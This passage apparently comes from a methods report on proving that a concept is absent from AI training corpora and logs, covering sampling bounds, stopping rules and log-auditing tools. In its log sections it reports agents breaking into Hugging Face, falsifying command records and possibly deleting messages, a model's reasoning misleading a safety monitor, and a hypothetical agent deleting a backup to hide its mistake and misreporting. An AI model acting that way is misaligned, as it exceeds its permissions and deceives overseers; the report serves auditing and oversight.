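*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives a rule for when reviewers can stop reading abstracts in a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical or scientific question. Reviewers draw the random sample at the end of the review instead of the beginning.

1. Read the documents in ranked order until relevant ones become scarce. Call the number of relevant documents found so far A and the number of unread documents N.
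2. Read unread documents at random. After n of them, k have been relevant.
3. Calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that the N could have contained if recall is still below the target t:

   K = (A + k)/t − A + 1, rounded down

4. Calculate the probability p of drawing k or fewer relevant documents in n draws if K of the N are relevant. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a fixed collection without putting anything back.
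5. Stop if p is below 5 percent. Otherwise keep reading.

In one of the paper's examples, the reviewers had found 45 relevant papers, 5,029 papers remained unread, and the recall target was 95 percent. K is then 3. If all the randomly sampled papers are irrelevant, p is about (1 − n/N)³, which falls below 5 percent after about 3,180 papers, or 63 percent of those remaining. Two of the unread papers were relevant, so the reviewers would probably have had to read more. In another example, the reviewers had found 228 relevant papers and 3,369 remained unread. K is then 13, and about 690 irrelevant papers in a row would be enough. The rule saves the most work when relevant documents are plentiful, because a 95 percent recall target then allows more of them to be missed.

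Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version without random reading, which treats the documents most recently read in ranked order as if they were a random sample of what remained. This is safe if a document near the top of the ranking is at least as likely to be relevant as one further down. On 21 sets of papers with a 95 percent target, the ranked version missed the target in 0.95 percent of runs and saved 17 percent of the reading, compared with 3.29 percent and 15 percent for the random version.

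The assumption behind the ranked version is riskier in an audit, because the only relevant documents left after filtering may be ones that the embedding model scores below ordinary text. The judge could then read millions of high-scoring documents without finding anything, and this would wrongly count as evidence about the low-scoring ones under the ranked version.

The rule also retests the hypothesis after each document. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not derive a correction for the repeated testing, but they simulated the random version one million times in each of six scenarios. Whenever recall was below the target at the start of random reading, the rule stopped too early in close to 5 percent of the trials, as intended.

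### Rules of thumb and recent tests

Many reviewers stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, say 50, or after reading a fixed share of the collection. A run of 50 irrelevant documents doesn't imply any particular recall, because the length needed depends on how many relevant documents exist and how well the program ranks them, and the reviewers don't know either. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a stopping rule should let the user set a recall target, give a reliable level of confidence that the review has reached it, and have no other settings that depend on these unknowns. It cites an evaluation in which stopping after 50 irrelevant documents gave a recall of 53 percent or lower in the worst 5 percent of runs.

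*When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) ran 35,000 simulated reviews on five sets of papers. To find every relevant paper, the reviewer had to read an average of 2.9 percent of one set and 76.9 percent of another. The longest run of irrelevant papers between two relevant ones was 61 percent of a set. Estimating the number of relevant papers from an initial sample, then stopping once that many had been found, worked reliably in only 2 percent of simulations. Such rules still seem to be common, though 57 of 96 published reviews that excluded papers automatically did not state their stopping rule, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*.

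The broadest comparison is *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 methods on 81 document sets in which people had judged every document. The hypergeometric rule was the only one that never stopped before reaching its target. With a target of 95 percent recall, reviewers using this rule reached the target and then read an average of 34 percent of the remaining documents before stopping. The quantile rule missed a target of 80 percent in 1 percent of simulations, well within its guarantee, and its average recall was 97 percent. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant documents gave an average recall of 34 percent.

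Müller-Hansen, who co-wrote the comparison, also co-invented the winning rule, as the article discloses. A rule with 95 percent confidence may fail in up to 5 percent of runs, so one that never fails makes reviewers read more documents than necessary. An earlier test, in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, agrees with these results. The hypergeometric rule reached 95 percent recall in every run. A rule that stops after rediscovering ten random relevant documents reached 70 percent recall, the level its inventors claim for it, in 97 percent of runs, but 95 percent recall in only 48 percent.

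These tests provide little evidence about very rare concepts. In their comparison, Repke and colleagues used sets that averaged 3,600 documents, 5 percent of them relevant, and excluded sets in which fewer than about 1 percent were relevant. The tests also treated people's decisions as correct, so they don't show how the rules perform when a language model does the judging.

The theory does indicate how to use the quantile rule with a language-model judge. If the same model judges both the sample and the search results, the certificate, like a cascade's guarantee, covers only documents that the model would recognise. The auditor can avoid this by having people judge the sample and by counting a sample document as reached only once the model has marked it relevant. If the model recognises 70 percent of relevant documents and the target is 80 percent, the auditor will then rarely obtain a certificate,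 which is the correct result.

Some researchers question whether recall is the right target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) objects that rules like the quantile rule certify recall without regard to cost. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop screening when the evidence is clear enough to decide whether a medical test is accurate. Their better method found only 31 to 42 percent of the relevant studies, yet reached the same decision as the full evidence in 93 to 97 percent of cases. This approach relies on an average that one more study rarely changes, so it doesn't suit an audit for absence, where one more document can reverse the conclusion.

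### When the sample contains nothing relevant

The quantile rule needs relevant documents in its sample, and a well-filtered collection may have none. The hypergeometric rule still works, but if the whole audit has found no relevant documents, A and k are both zero and K is 1 for every recall target, so the auditor would have to rule out even a single relevant document. Certifying an upper limit on the number of relevant documents is more practical.

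If a share θ of a large collection is relevant, a random sample of n documents contains no relevant ones with probability (1 − θ)^n. The 95 percent bound is the value of θ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n

If a search of one billion documents finds 400 relevant ones, and the auditor then samples 3,000 of the documents it did not return and finds none relevant, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that at most one in 1,000 of the unreturned documents is relevant. That could still be about a million documents, so the certified recall is 400 out of about 1,000,400, or 0.04 percent. True recall could be 100 percent, but the sample is too small to show it. To certify a recall of 95 percent, the auditor would have to rule out 22 or more missed documents, which would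 take a sample of about 127 million with no relevant documents in it.

To rule out M or more relevant documents, suppose the judge reads a random fraction f of the collection and recognises a share q of the relevant documents it reads. Each relevant document then escapes with probability 1 − qf, and all M escape with probability of about (1 − qf)^M. Setting this to 5 percent gives

f = (1 − 0.05^(1/M)) / q

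The table applies the formula to one billion documents.

| Relevant documents to rule out | Random documents, perfect judge | Random documents, judge that catches 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 or more | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 or more | 3.0 million | 3.7 million |
| 250 or more | 11.9 million | 14.9 million |
| 10 or more | 259 million | 324 million |
| 2 or more | 776 million | 970 million |
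| 1 or more | 950 million | impossible |

Ruling out a single relevant document with 95 percent confidence requires reading 95 percent of the collection, because the document has a 5 percent chance of being in the unread part. A judge that catches 80 percent of relevant documents can't reach that confidence even by reading the whole collection once, because it would miss the document one time in five.

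The row for 250 is the most useful for training data, because a few hundred documents can be enough to change how a model behaves. At the prices given earlier, Qwen 3.6 27B could read 14.9 million pieces of 2,000 tokens for about $9,500. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have to check about 15,000 pieces, which is a lot of work but feasible for an auditor.

If people confirm that one of the flagged documents is relevant, the claim of complete absence is false, but the auditor can still bound the total number of relevant documents. The 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 with one relevant document in the sample and 6.3 with two. With one hit and a perfect judge, the auditor therefore needs a sample of about 19 million documents to rule out 250 or more relevant ones. The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted hits beforehand. Drawing more documents after an unwelcome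 hit until the bound looks acceptable is another case of repeated looks.

The auditor also has to draw the documents one at a time from the whole collection. Reading 12 randomly chosen files of one million documents each is not equivalent, because the relevant documents may all be in a few files that the auditor didn't choose.

### Surveys for freedom from disease

Veterinarians have the same problem when they want to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. They choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that the survey has to be able to detect, and establish the sensitivity of the test before they collect any samples. The usual sample size formula, from a 1982 Australian field manual by Cannon and Roe, is

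n ≈ (1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

where C is the confidence level, N the number of animals and D the number infected at the design prevalence. For an imperfect test, they divide by its sensitivity, as in the formula for documents.

In a herd of 500 with a design prevalence of 2 percent, D is 10. The survey needs to test about 129 animals if the test is perfect and about 160 if it detects 80 percent of infections. If every animal tests negative, the veterinarian can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than ten animals in the herd are infected. For one billion documents and a D of 250, the formula gives a sample of 11.9 million documents, the same as before.

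A veterinarian can often claim more than the numbers alone support, because a contagious disease that has been in a herd for months has usually spread. If fewer than ten animals can be infected, probably none are. Documents do not infect one another, and although copying gives some relevant web pages many duplicates, a single diary entry can remain in a corpus indefinitely without a second one appearing. An auditor therefore has to justify a tolerated number of documents by the harm they could do, not by assuming that smaller nonzero numbers are unlikely.

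### Using search scores to tighten the bound

A random sample doesn't use the search scores, which indicate where relevant documents are likely to be. Suppose the judge instead reads the ten million highest-scoring documents out of a billion and finds none relevant. If the judge is perfect and each relevant document independently had a chance g of being in that top 1 percent, the chance of missing all M of them is (1 − g)^M.

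If the scores are no better than chance, g is 1 percent, and the result rules out 299 or more relevant documents, just as a random sample of that size would. If g is 50 percent, it rules out five or more, and if g is 90 percent, two or more. The same reading supports very different bounds depending on the value assumed for g.

Without that assumption, the scores help very little. The auditor knows that the top ten million documents are clean, but 990 million remain. Even if 3,000 random documents from that remainder are clean, it could still contain up to about 990,000 relevant ones. The auditor can measure g with known relevant documents. If 59 planted documents all score in the top 1 percent, this supports a g of at least 95 percent for documents like them. The risk of error in this measurement adds to the risk in the bound, so an auditor who wants 95 percent confidence overall could allow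 a 2.5 percent risk for each, which requires more planted documents.

Yang and colleagues instead treat each score as the probability that a document is relevant, and add up the probabilities of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed. This requires the probabilities to be accurate on average, which is hard to check for rare concepts. Suppose a billion documents are unread. If the model gives each a probability of one in ten million, the estimate is 100 missed documents, and if it gives each one in a million, the estimate is 1,000. A sample of a few thousand labelled documents is too small to show which probability is right.

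Yang and colleagues found that the method came close to its recall targets in their tests. Repke and colleagues found that the version with a confidence interval also did fairly well, but in about 4 percent of cases it stopped too early and missed up to half of the relevant documents. Buscar, a stopping tool from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has a "bias" setting for how much better than chance the ranking is. The institute warns that it has validated only a bias of 1, which is the plain hypergeometric rule.

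### What a sample cannot certify

A random sample cannot show that the decision rule fits the concept. If the rule is a list of words, the judge can apply it correctly to 15 million documents and still pass thousands of scenes of unspoken grief. A critic could then reject the absence claim without disputing the statistics.

A larger sample also doesn't make up for a kind of document that the judge never recognises. If the judge cannot read a cipher, q is zero for diaries written in it, and the judge will miss them all at any sample size. An average sensitivity can hide this problem. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of relevant documents in ordinary text, but a filter built on a similar model has already removed the ones that are easy to recognise. If the judge catches only 10 percent of those that remain, the sample of 14.9 million documents can rule out only a total of about 2,000 or more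 relevant documents, instead of the intended 250 or more.

The certificate covers only the list from which the auditor drew the sample. Texts that the search index dropped for being too short cannot be selected, nor can a missing batch of transcripts, like the one Anthropic's first review overlooked, or documents that arrive after the draw. Lewis and colleagues leave growing collections to future work. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the raw files, record how many there were and when they were counted, and check that number against an independent count, such as the developer's record of what the model was trained on.

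## Searching conversation and agent logs

A training corpus stays fixed while an auditor lists its files and draws a sample, but logs gain new sessions every day, and companies delete old sessions or restrict who may read them. A chatbot's log records what the users and the chatbot wrote. The log of an agent, a model that acts by running commands and using software, also records every command and its output. In either kind of log, a single relevant event can span dozens of messages.

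### Events that no single message shows

Suppose an auditor wants to show that an agent never destroyed data to hide its own mistake. In message 12 of one session, the agent learns that it has overwritten a customer's table. In message 60, it writes a script called `tidy.sh`. It runs the script in message 95, deleting the only backup, and reports in message 96 that the cleanup is finished. Each message looks like ordinary maintenance, so a search over embedded messages would probably rank all four low. An embedding of the whole session would mostly reflect its other messages.

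A language model can summarise the session as "the agent deleted the only backup after overwriting a table", which would score high against the query. This works only if the model connects message 12 with message 95. Summaries also drop passing remarks. If a chatbot says "I dread being switched off" while helping with a tax form, the summary will probably mention only the tax form.

An auditor can embed messages, sessions and summaries separately, and send a session to the judge if any of the three passes its cutoff. The decision rule should apply to whole sessions, so that the judge also gets the messages before and after the one that matched.

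Some sessions are too long for a model to read at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A program has to cut such a transcript into windows, and the overwritten table and the deleted backup can end up in different ones. Overlapping windows help if the two are close together. If they are further apart, the model can pass notes from one window to the next, but it has to record the overwritten table before knowing why it matters.

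Much of an agent's log is also machine output that embeds poorly. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages and files on a shared board. About 87 percent of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were pieces of encoded files, and embedding one piece would capture almost none of the file's content. METR had to group and order the pieces before decoding them, and it fully decoded 4,489 of 5,855 files. An auditor should decode what can be decoded before embedding anything, and count the rest as unsearched.

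### Searching summaries of private conversations

Privacy rules may prevent an auditor from searching the conversations themselves. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude without reading individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information could leak from this system, explains how the system works. A language model extracts a short description from each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups with few chats or users (for example, fewer than 50 chats), and has a model summarise each remaining group. Another model grades the summaries for privacy.

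Clio uses embeddings to group chats, not to rank them against an auditor's query. It suits questions about common uses, but its privacy protections remove the rare cases that an auditor checking for absence needs to find. If one chat in 100,000 is relevant, a run over a million chats includes about ten. If the ten form their own group, the system discards it. If they join a larger group about poetry, the summary will mention poetry rather than the concept. If the concept is a chatbot's claims to be conscious, a description of the user's request can also miss it, because those claims are in the chatbot's replies.

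An auditor who has to work through such a system can ask its operator to extract an answer to the decision rule itself, such as "Does the assistant say that it has feelings?", and report how many chats get a yes. The total alone reveals little about any user, so the operator might agree to release it even when it is below 50. The auditor can measure recall by planting conversations before the extraction step.

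Stored safety flags are another kind of summary, and they can be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting for internal traffic turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the recording of flags. It affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people between May 2025 and April 2026. A search of the flags for that traffic would have returned nothing regardless of what the chats contained, so only the raw transcripts could show what was there.

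### Tools that have a model read each transcript

Several newer tools skip the embedding search and have a language model read the transcripts. One is Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model checks each transcript separately against a written rule, for example whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the results. *Search and Clustering* documents an older version of this search, which Transluce no longer recommends as the main method. In the newer version, a coding agent plans the investigation. According to *Docent Agent*, the agent queries the runs' metadata (such as scores), reads individual transcripts, and cites the runs behind each claim in its report.

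Citations make it easy to check a hit, but an empty result comes with no citations. If the agent first narrows the collection to failed runs, it misses any successful run where the relevant event occurred. An auditor has to inspect the plan and confirm that the reading step covers every transcript.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool built with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The tool has two kinds of scanner, one that uses a model to read transcripts and one that searches them for text patterns. An example scanner from UK AISI searches the assistant's messages for "password", "secret" and "token", so it would miss a password that appears only in a command's output.

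Scout lets users compare a scanner's results with transcripts labelled by people, so an auditor can measure the recognition rate for the audit's own rule. The labelled set should include relevant transcripts that are as hard to recognise as the backup example. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built its own system of model reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts for people to read.

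Even when a model reads every transcript, it may not read all of each one. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Scout omits system messages (the operator's standing instructions) by default, and users can also omit the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. Omitting these instructions can hide that an action was forbidden.

Anthropic measured the effect of such choices when it tested a monitor on transcripts of its models' break-ins. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when given the model's reasoning, in which the model kept insisting that the environment was simulated, and about 50 percent without it. The result was the opposite for an internal research model. The monitor flagged nothing when given only the instructions, commands and output, and it caught the incident only because the model had written about the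 harm in its reasoning. An auditor can run the judge on each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and keep anything flagged either time.

### Anthropic's two scans of its test runs

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on July 23, 2026, and had identified the three break-ins by the next day. It used an agentic search, in which a model decides what to look for and where. The search missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. Staff came across that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

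The wider scan first searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed.

This first stage suits an absence claim because it searches for something nearly every relevant transcript must contain. A model cannot break into an outside company's systems without connecting to them, and a connection usually leaves an address in the log. Deception and fear have no similarly reliable marker, so an auditor looking for them could not safely discard 98 percent of the transcripts this way.

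The scan could still miss a break-in if the log cut off the relevant output or contained the address only in encoded form. To test for this, an auditor could run harmless sessions that connect to the internet in various ways and count how many the first stage flags. The second stage depends on Claude's judgment, and the monitor results show that a model's reasoning can mislead another model that reads it.

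Rediscovering the four known incidents is even weaker evidence than their small number suggests. They involved seven runs, but four of the runs were repeats of one evaluation and attacked the same target. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and a scan that worked well on that partner's transcripts could work less well on others.

### METR's check for missing transcripts

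In the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators estimated how many transcripts a search had missed. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack, such as Hugging Face's domain name. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, so they drew 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the transcripts they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the agent activity.

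OpenAI then searched for transcripts that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators' software found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and METR believes that six more came from agents in the set.

METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That slightly overstates the evidence, because tracing 99 of 100 sampled messages supports a share of at least 95.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. A high share of messages can also be consistent with a larger share of agents missing. If 60 agents had each written one of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, losing all their transcripts would have left out 0.1 percent of the messages but 5 percent of the agents.

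This check works because the board is a record of the same events that is independent of the search for transcripts. Auditors of other systems can use network logs or billing records in the same way. But the check misses agents that communicated only through other channels, and METR found some communication there. The transcripts also had gaps, and more than 7 percent of them contained command records that the agents had falsified. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the underlying software, so METR could not rule out deleted messages.

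METR had a model scan the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, but scans still missed relevant cases. An earlier scan for deception missed the falsified command records, while a scan written specifically for tampering led to at least 96 cases. Another scan, for deleted messages, revealed a communication channel that the scan for communication channels had missed. An auditor should therefore write several narrow rules for a broad concept and read the near misses from each. METR spent an estimated $400,000 in computing credits on the whole investigation and still warned that its scans for deception could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

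### The sample of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they asked for ChatGPT logs related to their articles. In a brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations, which leaves only limited metadata, such as the date, searchable, and that it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations.

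They then disagreed about how to search it. OpenAI wanted to apply search terms and hand over only the matches. The brief cites the plaintiffs' estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample, were potentially relevant. The judges ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

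OpenAI's proposal would have protected the privacy of more users, but the plaintiffs could not have told from the matches what the search terms missed. For example, a search for the newspaper's name would miss an answer that reproduced three paragraphs of an article without naming the paper. With the full sample, the plaintiffs can compare the chatbot's answers with the articles. They can also calculate rates. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they wanted these for expert analysis of matters such as how often ChatGPT attributed false statements to the paper.

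If a perfect judge read a random sample of 20 million conversations and found nothing relevant, the archive could still hold up to about 150 relevant ones per billion. This bound requires random selection, but in this case the plaintiffs chose the conversations from a list of metadata, so an auditor would need to know how they chose.

The result of a search also depends on the period the logs cover. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected text. Logs from after such a change can be nearly free of copied articles, and an auditor can't use them to infer what the earlier logs contain.

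### Counting sessions instead of messages

The bounds for training text assume that the auditor draws each document separately. With logs, auditors usually draw whole sessions, because a judge needs the context. Messages in one session tend to resemble one another, so 20 messages from one session reveal less about the archive than 20 from different sessions. The standard correction is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

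where n is the number of messages read, m the number per session and ρ the correlation between messages in the same session. If ρ is 0, one message tells the auditor nothing about the others. If ρ is 1, either all the messages in a session are relevant or none are.

Suppose the auditor reads 525 sessions of 20 messages each, or 10,500 messages, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the messages count as about 1,000 independent ones. If none is relevant, the 3/n bound on prevalence is about one message in 333, compared with one in 3,500 if all 10,500 were independent.

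An auditor who finds nothing relevant can't estimate ρ, because every message in the sample has the same label. The safe choice is to count sessions, which doesn't require ρ, and report with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one session in 175 contains a relevant message. Sessions can be correlated too, as with the four repeated runs in Anthropic's review. If a few customers produce most of the traffic, or many runs share one test environment, the auditor should draw customers or environments at random and count those.

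Drawing 10,500 messages individually from the whole archive avoids the correction, but the judge would then have to read context from nearly 10,500 sessions instead of 525.

### Bounds for an archive that keeps growing

Suppose an auditor reads 100 random sessions a day for 300 days and finds nothing relevant. The 30,000 sessions support the claim that, on average over the period, fewer than one session in 10,000 was relevant. If a software update on the last day made 1 percent of sessions relevant, that day's sample would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. The last day's sample alone supports only the claim that fewer than 3 percent of that day's sessions were relevant. Auditors should therefore take larger samples after a change of model, instructions or tools, and report the new period separately.

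Checking the same archive repeatedly invalidates an ordinary bound, just as it invalidates an elusion test. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving a new bound after each session is read, with at most a 5 percent chance that any of the bounds is false. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

One way to build a confidence sequence uses imaginary bets. To test whether the prevalence could be as high as θ, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on each sampled session being irrelevant, at odds that would be fair if the prevalence were θ. Each irrelevant session multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − θ), and a relevant one reduces it to zero. If the prevalence really is θ or higher, the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore rule out θ once

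(1 / (1 − θ))^n ≥ 20

This is the same condition as (1 − θ)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives the usual bound of 3/n. As long as nothing relevant turns up, the auditor can update that bound after every session without correction.

After one relevant session, the stake is gone and the bound can never improve. To prevent this, the auditor can place half of the stake on more cautious bets, which would do best if the prevalence were θ/10. A relevant session then reduces that half by only 90 percent. The bound is about 3.1/n with no relevant sessions and 6.7/n with one, compared with 3.0/n and 4.7/n for a sample size fixed in advance.

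If an auditor certifies each new month separately, each certificate needs its own share of the total allowed risk of error. With a 5 percent risk each month, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year can reach 46 percent. The auditor can instead allow a risk of 5 percent divided by k(k + 1) in month k, which gives 2.5 percent in the first month and 0.83 percent in the second. These risks add up to no more than 5 percent however long the audit continues. By the twelfth month, a sample with no examples of the concept has to be about 2.7 times as large as for an ordinary 95 percent certificate with the same bound.

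## Corpora built to exclude a concept, and what got through

People who build a training corpus can remove every document that looks suspicious, while an auditor of logs has to take the records as they are. A false alarm only loses the builders some text, so they can use a much wider filter than an auditor whose judge has to read every match. Builders who checked their corpora closely still found relevant text that had got through.

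### Consciousness

The LessWrong proposal for a corpus without mentions of consciousness does not yet have a rule for deciding what text to remove. Its two proposers would like philosophers to sort text into classes, and would then choose which classes to exclude. They plan to find that text with several methods, including language models, and to have an independent red-teamer try to get mentions of consciousness past those methods. They estimate that preparing the data would cost about $30,000 for a first dataset and $1 million for a trillion-parameter model, and that the compute for a meaningful experiment would cost $3 million to $30 million.

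At the prices given earlier, $1 million would pay for Qwen 3.5 9B to read about 11 trillion tokens once, and $30,000 would pay for about 340 billion. The budget looks realistic for one complete reading, but it leaves little for people to check what the model flags or for a second reading if the red-teamer finds a gap. The proposers would also publish the text they removed, so critics could see what the filter caught and look for similar documents it missed.

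The researcher who commented on the proposal, and who is already building such a corpus, has trained models of about three billion parameters and plans to go up to eight billion. He had spent about a month trying to make his filters catch everything, and found it "quite difficult". He had not published any results when he commented, but hoped to release preliminary ones within about two weeks. He gave no recall figure, so his comment doesn't show how often the filters miss something.

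He does not plan to ask his models whether they are conscious, because the word would not appear in properly filtered training data. Instead he would look for odd intuitions that people have about their own experience, such as the idea that a mind could exist apart from its body. This makes filtering harder, because the filter would also have to cover ghost stories and accounts of reincarnation, which express the same intuition without mentioning consciousness. Another commenter objects that unless the filtering is very thorough, such questions will show where the filter's boundary lies and nothing about the model's inner life.

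A source chosen because it seems free of the concept, rather than filtered to remove it, may still contain it. Šekrst uses WikiBERT, a model trained on Wikipedia, to represent a system trained only on factual, objective knowledge. But Wikipedia has long articles on consciousness and on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, so the corpus would fail almost any decision rule for this concept. WikiBERT also cannot answer prompts or write new text, as Šekrst acknowledges, so the fact that it produces no text about consciousness is not evidence that it lacks the concept.

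*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines where chatbots' statements about their own minds come from. It uses Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. Šekrst counted set phrases in two pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets, and tracked how the models described themselves across 66 stages of pretraining. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller post-training set of example dialogues.

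Such dialogues amount to about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with four trillion for pretraining. A phrase that occurred the same number of times in both would be about 6,700 times as dense in the dialogues. An auditor who searched only the pretraining data would cover 99.985 percent of the text but miss the dialogues, where the denials are concentrated.

Counting phrases suits Šekrst's aim of finding where particular wording came from. It is much weaker evidence about a concept, because exact string search misses other wordings. Šekrst notes that pretraining text is full of anthropomorphism, so a corpus can have almost none of the counted phrases and still contain a great deal about machines with minds.

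### Dates

Filtering text by date seems much easier than filtering out consciousness, because most books carry a year of publication. *A Language Model from 1913* describes building a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913 and training a model, TypewriterLM, on it. Almost 98 percent of the text came from Harvard Library's digitised books. The researchers filtered these by catalogue date, then used rules to remove traces of later handling, such as ownership stamps and web addresses.

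The trained model still answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The team found the likely cause in the catalogue, which has one primary date for each record. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the series began, so later volumes of a series that started before 1913 could pass the filter.

The Czechoslovakia answer probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the team traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The team has not found the source of a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

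A simple search of the text would probably have found these volumes. An annual report repeats its own year on many pages, so the builder could count the four-digit numbers from 1914 onwards in each file and inspect the files with the most. Some matches would be quantities or page numbers, and the search would miss later text that mentions no year, such as a modern editor's footnote.

More than one corpus has this problem. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936, according to *A Language Model from 1913*. In one run it also dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

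Modern text can also enter through post-training, because example dialogues usually come from living people or current language models. In TypewriterLM's examples, an answer could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected every answer that broke this rule, allowing only small corrections for scanning errors and word endings. A computer can check such a rule completely, which is rare. However, the rule restricts words, not ideas, and it did not apply to the questions. Claude Opus, a current model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for knowledge from after the cutoff.

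Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had a harder task, because the open collections of old Chinese texts have no publication dates. Liu wanted only text composed before 1840, regardless of when it was printed. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557, because the program matched his surname to the dynasty's name. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, but it included scattered material from as late as the twentieth century.

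For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Liu also used rules to drop books or delete paragraphs with signs of a later date, such as the names of later emperors' reigns or of modern publishers. Liu kept another 5,291 books from Buddhist and Daoist canons without dating each one. After duplicates were removed, the corpus had 12,262 books.

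Liu then searched the new training file for the same signs the rules had used. The name of the Guangxu reign, which began in 1875, had gone from 2,633 occurrences to none. Liu points out that this only confirms that the rules ran.

The more useful audit looked for signs that the rules had not used, and it found several kinds of later text:

- 14 dates between 1841 and 1850, in 11 books, because the rule for reign names started with the reign that began in 1851
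- 2,741 notes by a medical classic's editor of 1924
- 15 notes or prefaces by Japanese copyists and editors, dated 1841 to 1928
- at least four whole books that may date from after 1840

The four books make up 0.05 percent of the text, and Liu gives no total for the rest. The released book list marks the affected files.

An auditor can copy this method by keeping some detectors out of the filter. To exclude consciousness, for example, the builder could filter with half of a list of terms and search the result with the other half. Many matches in that search would show that the filter has low recall. Finding none would be weaker evidence of high recall, because whoever wrote the list probably overlooked the same kinds of text in both halves.

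Liu also inspected 150 of the books that the language model had dated to before 1840, and found one probable error and one doubtful case. Most of the 150 came from the part of the collection where errors were most likely, so they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Even a random sample of 150 with no errors would have been consistent with errors in about 2 percent of the books, or about 170 of the 8,359 that Liu kept because of the model's dating.

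### Hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* defines its target through WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The team wanted to remove documents that would teach a model this biology.

The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, and these made up 91.58 percent of the pretraining data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents selected which of the rest to remove.

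The blocklist limits the recall of the whole filter, because the classifier never receives the documents that the blocklist has cleared:

filter recall = (share of relevant documents with at least two listed terms) × (share of those that the classifier flags)

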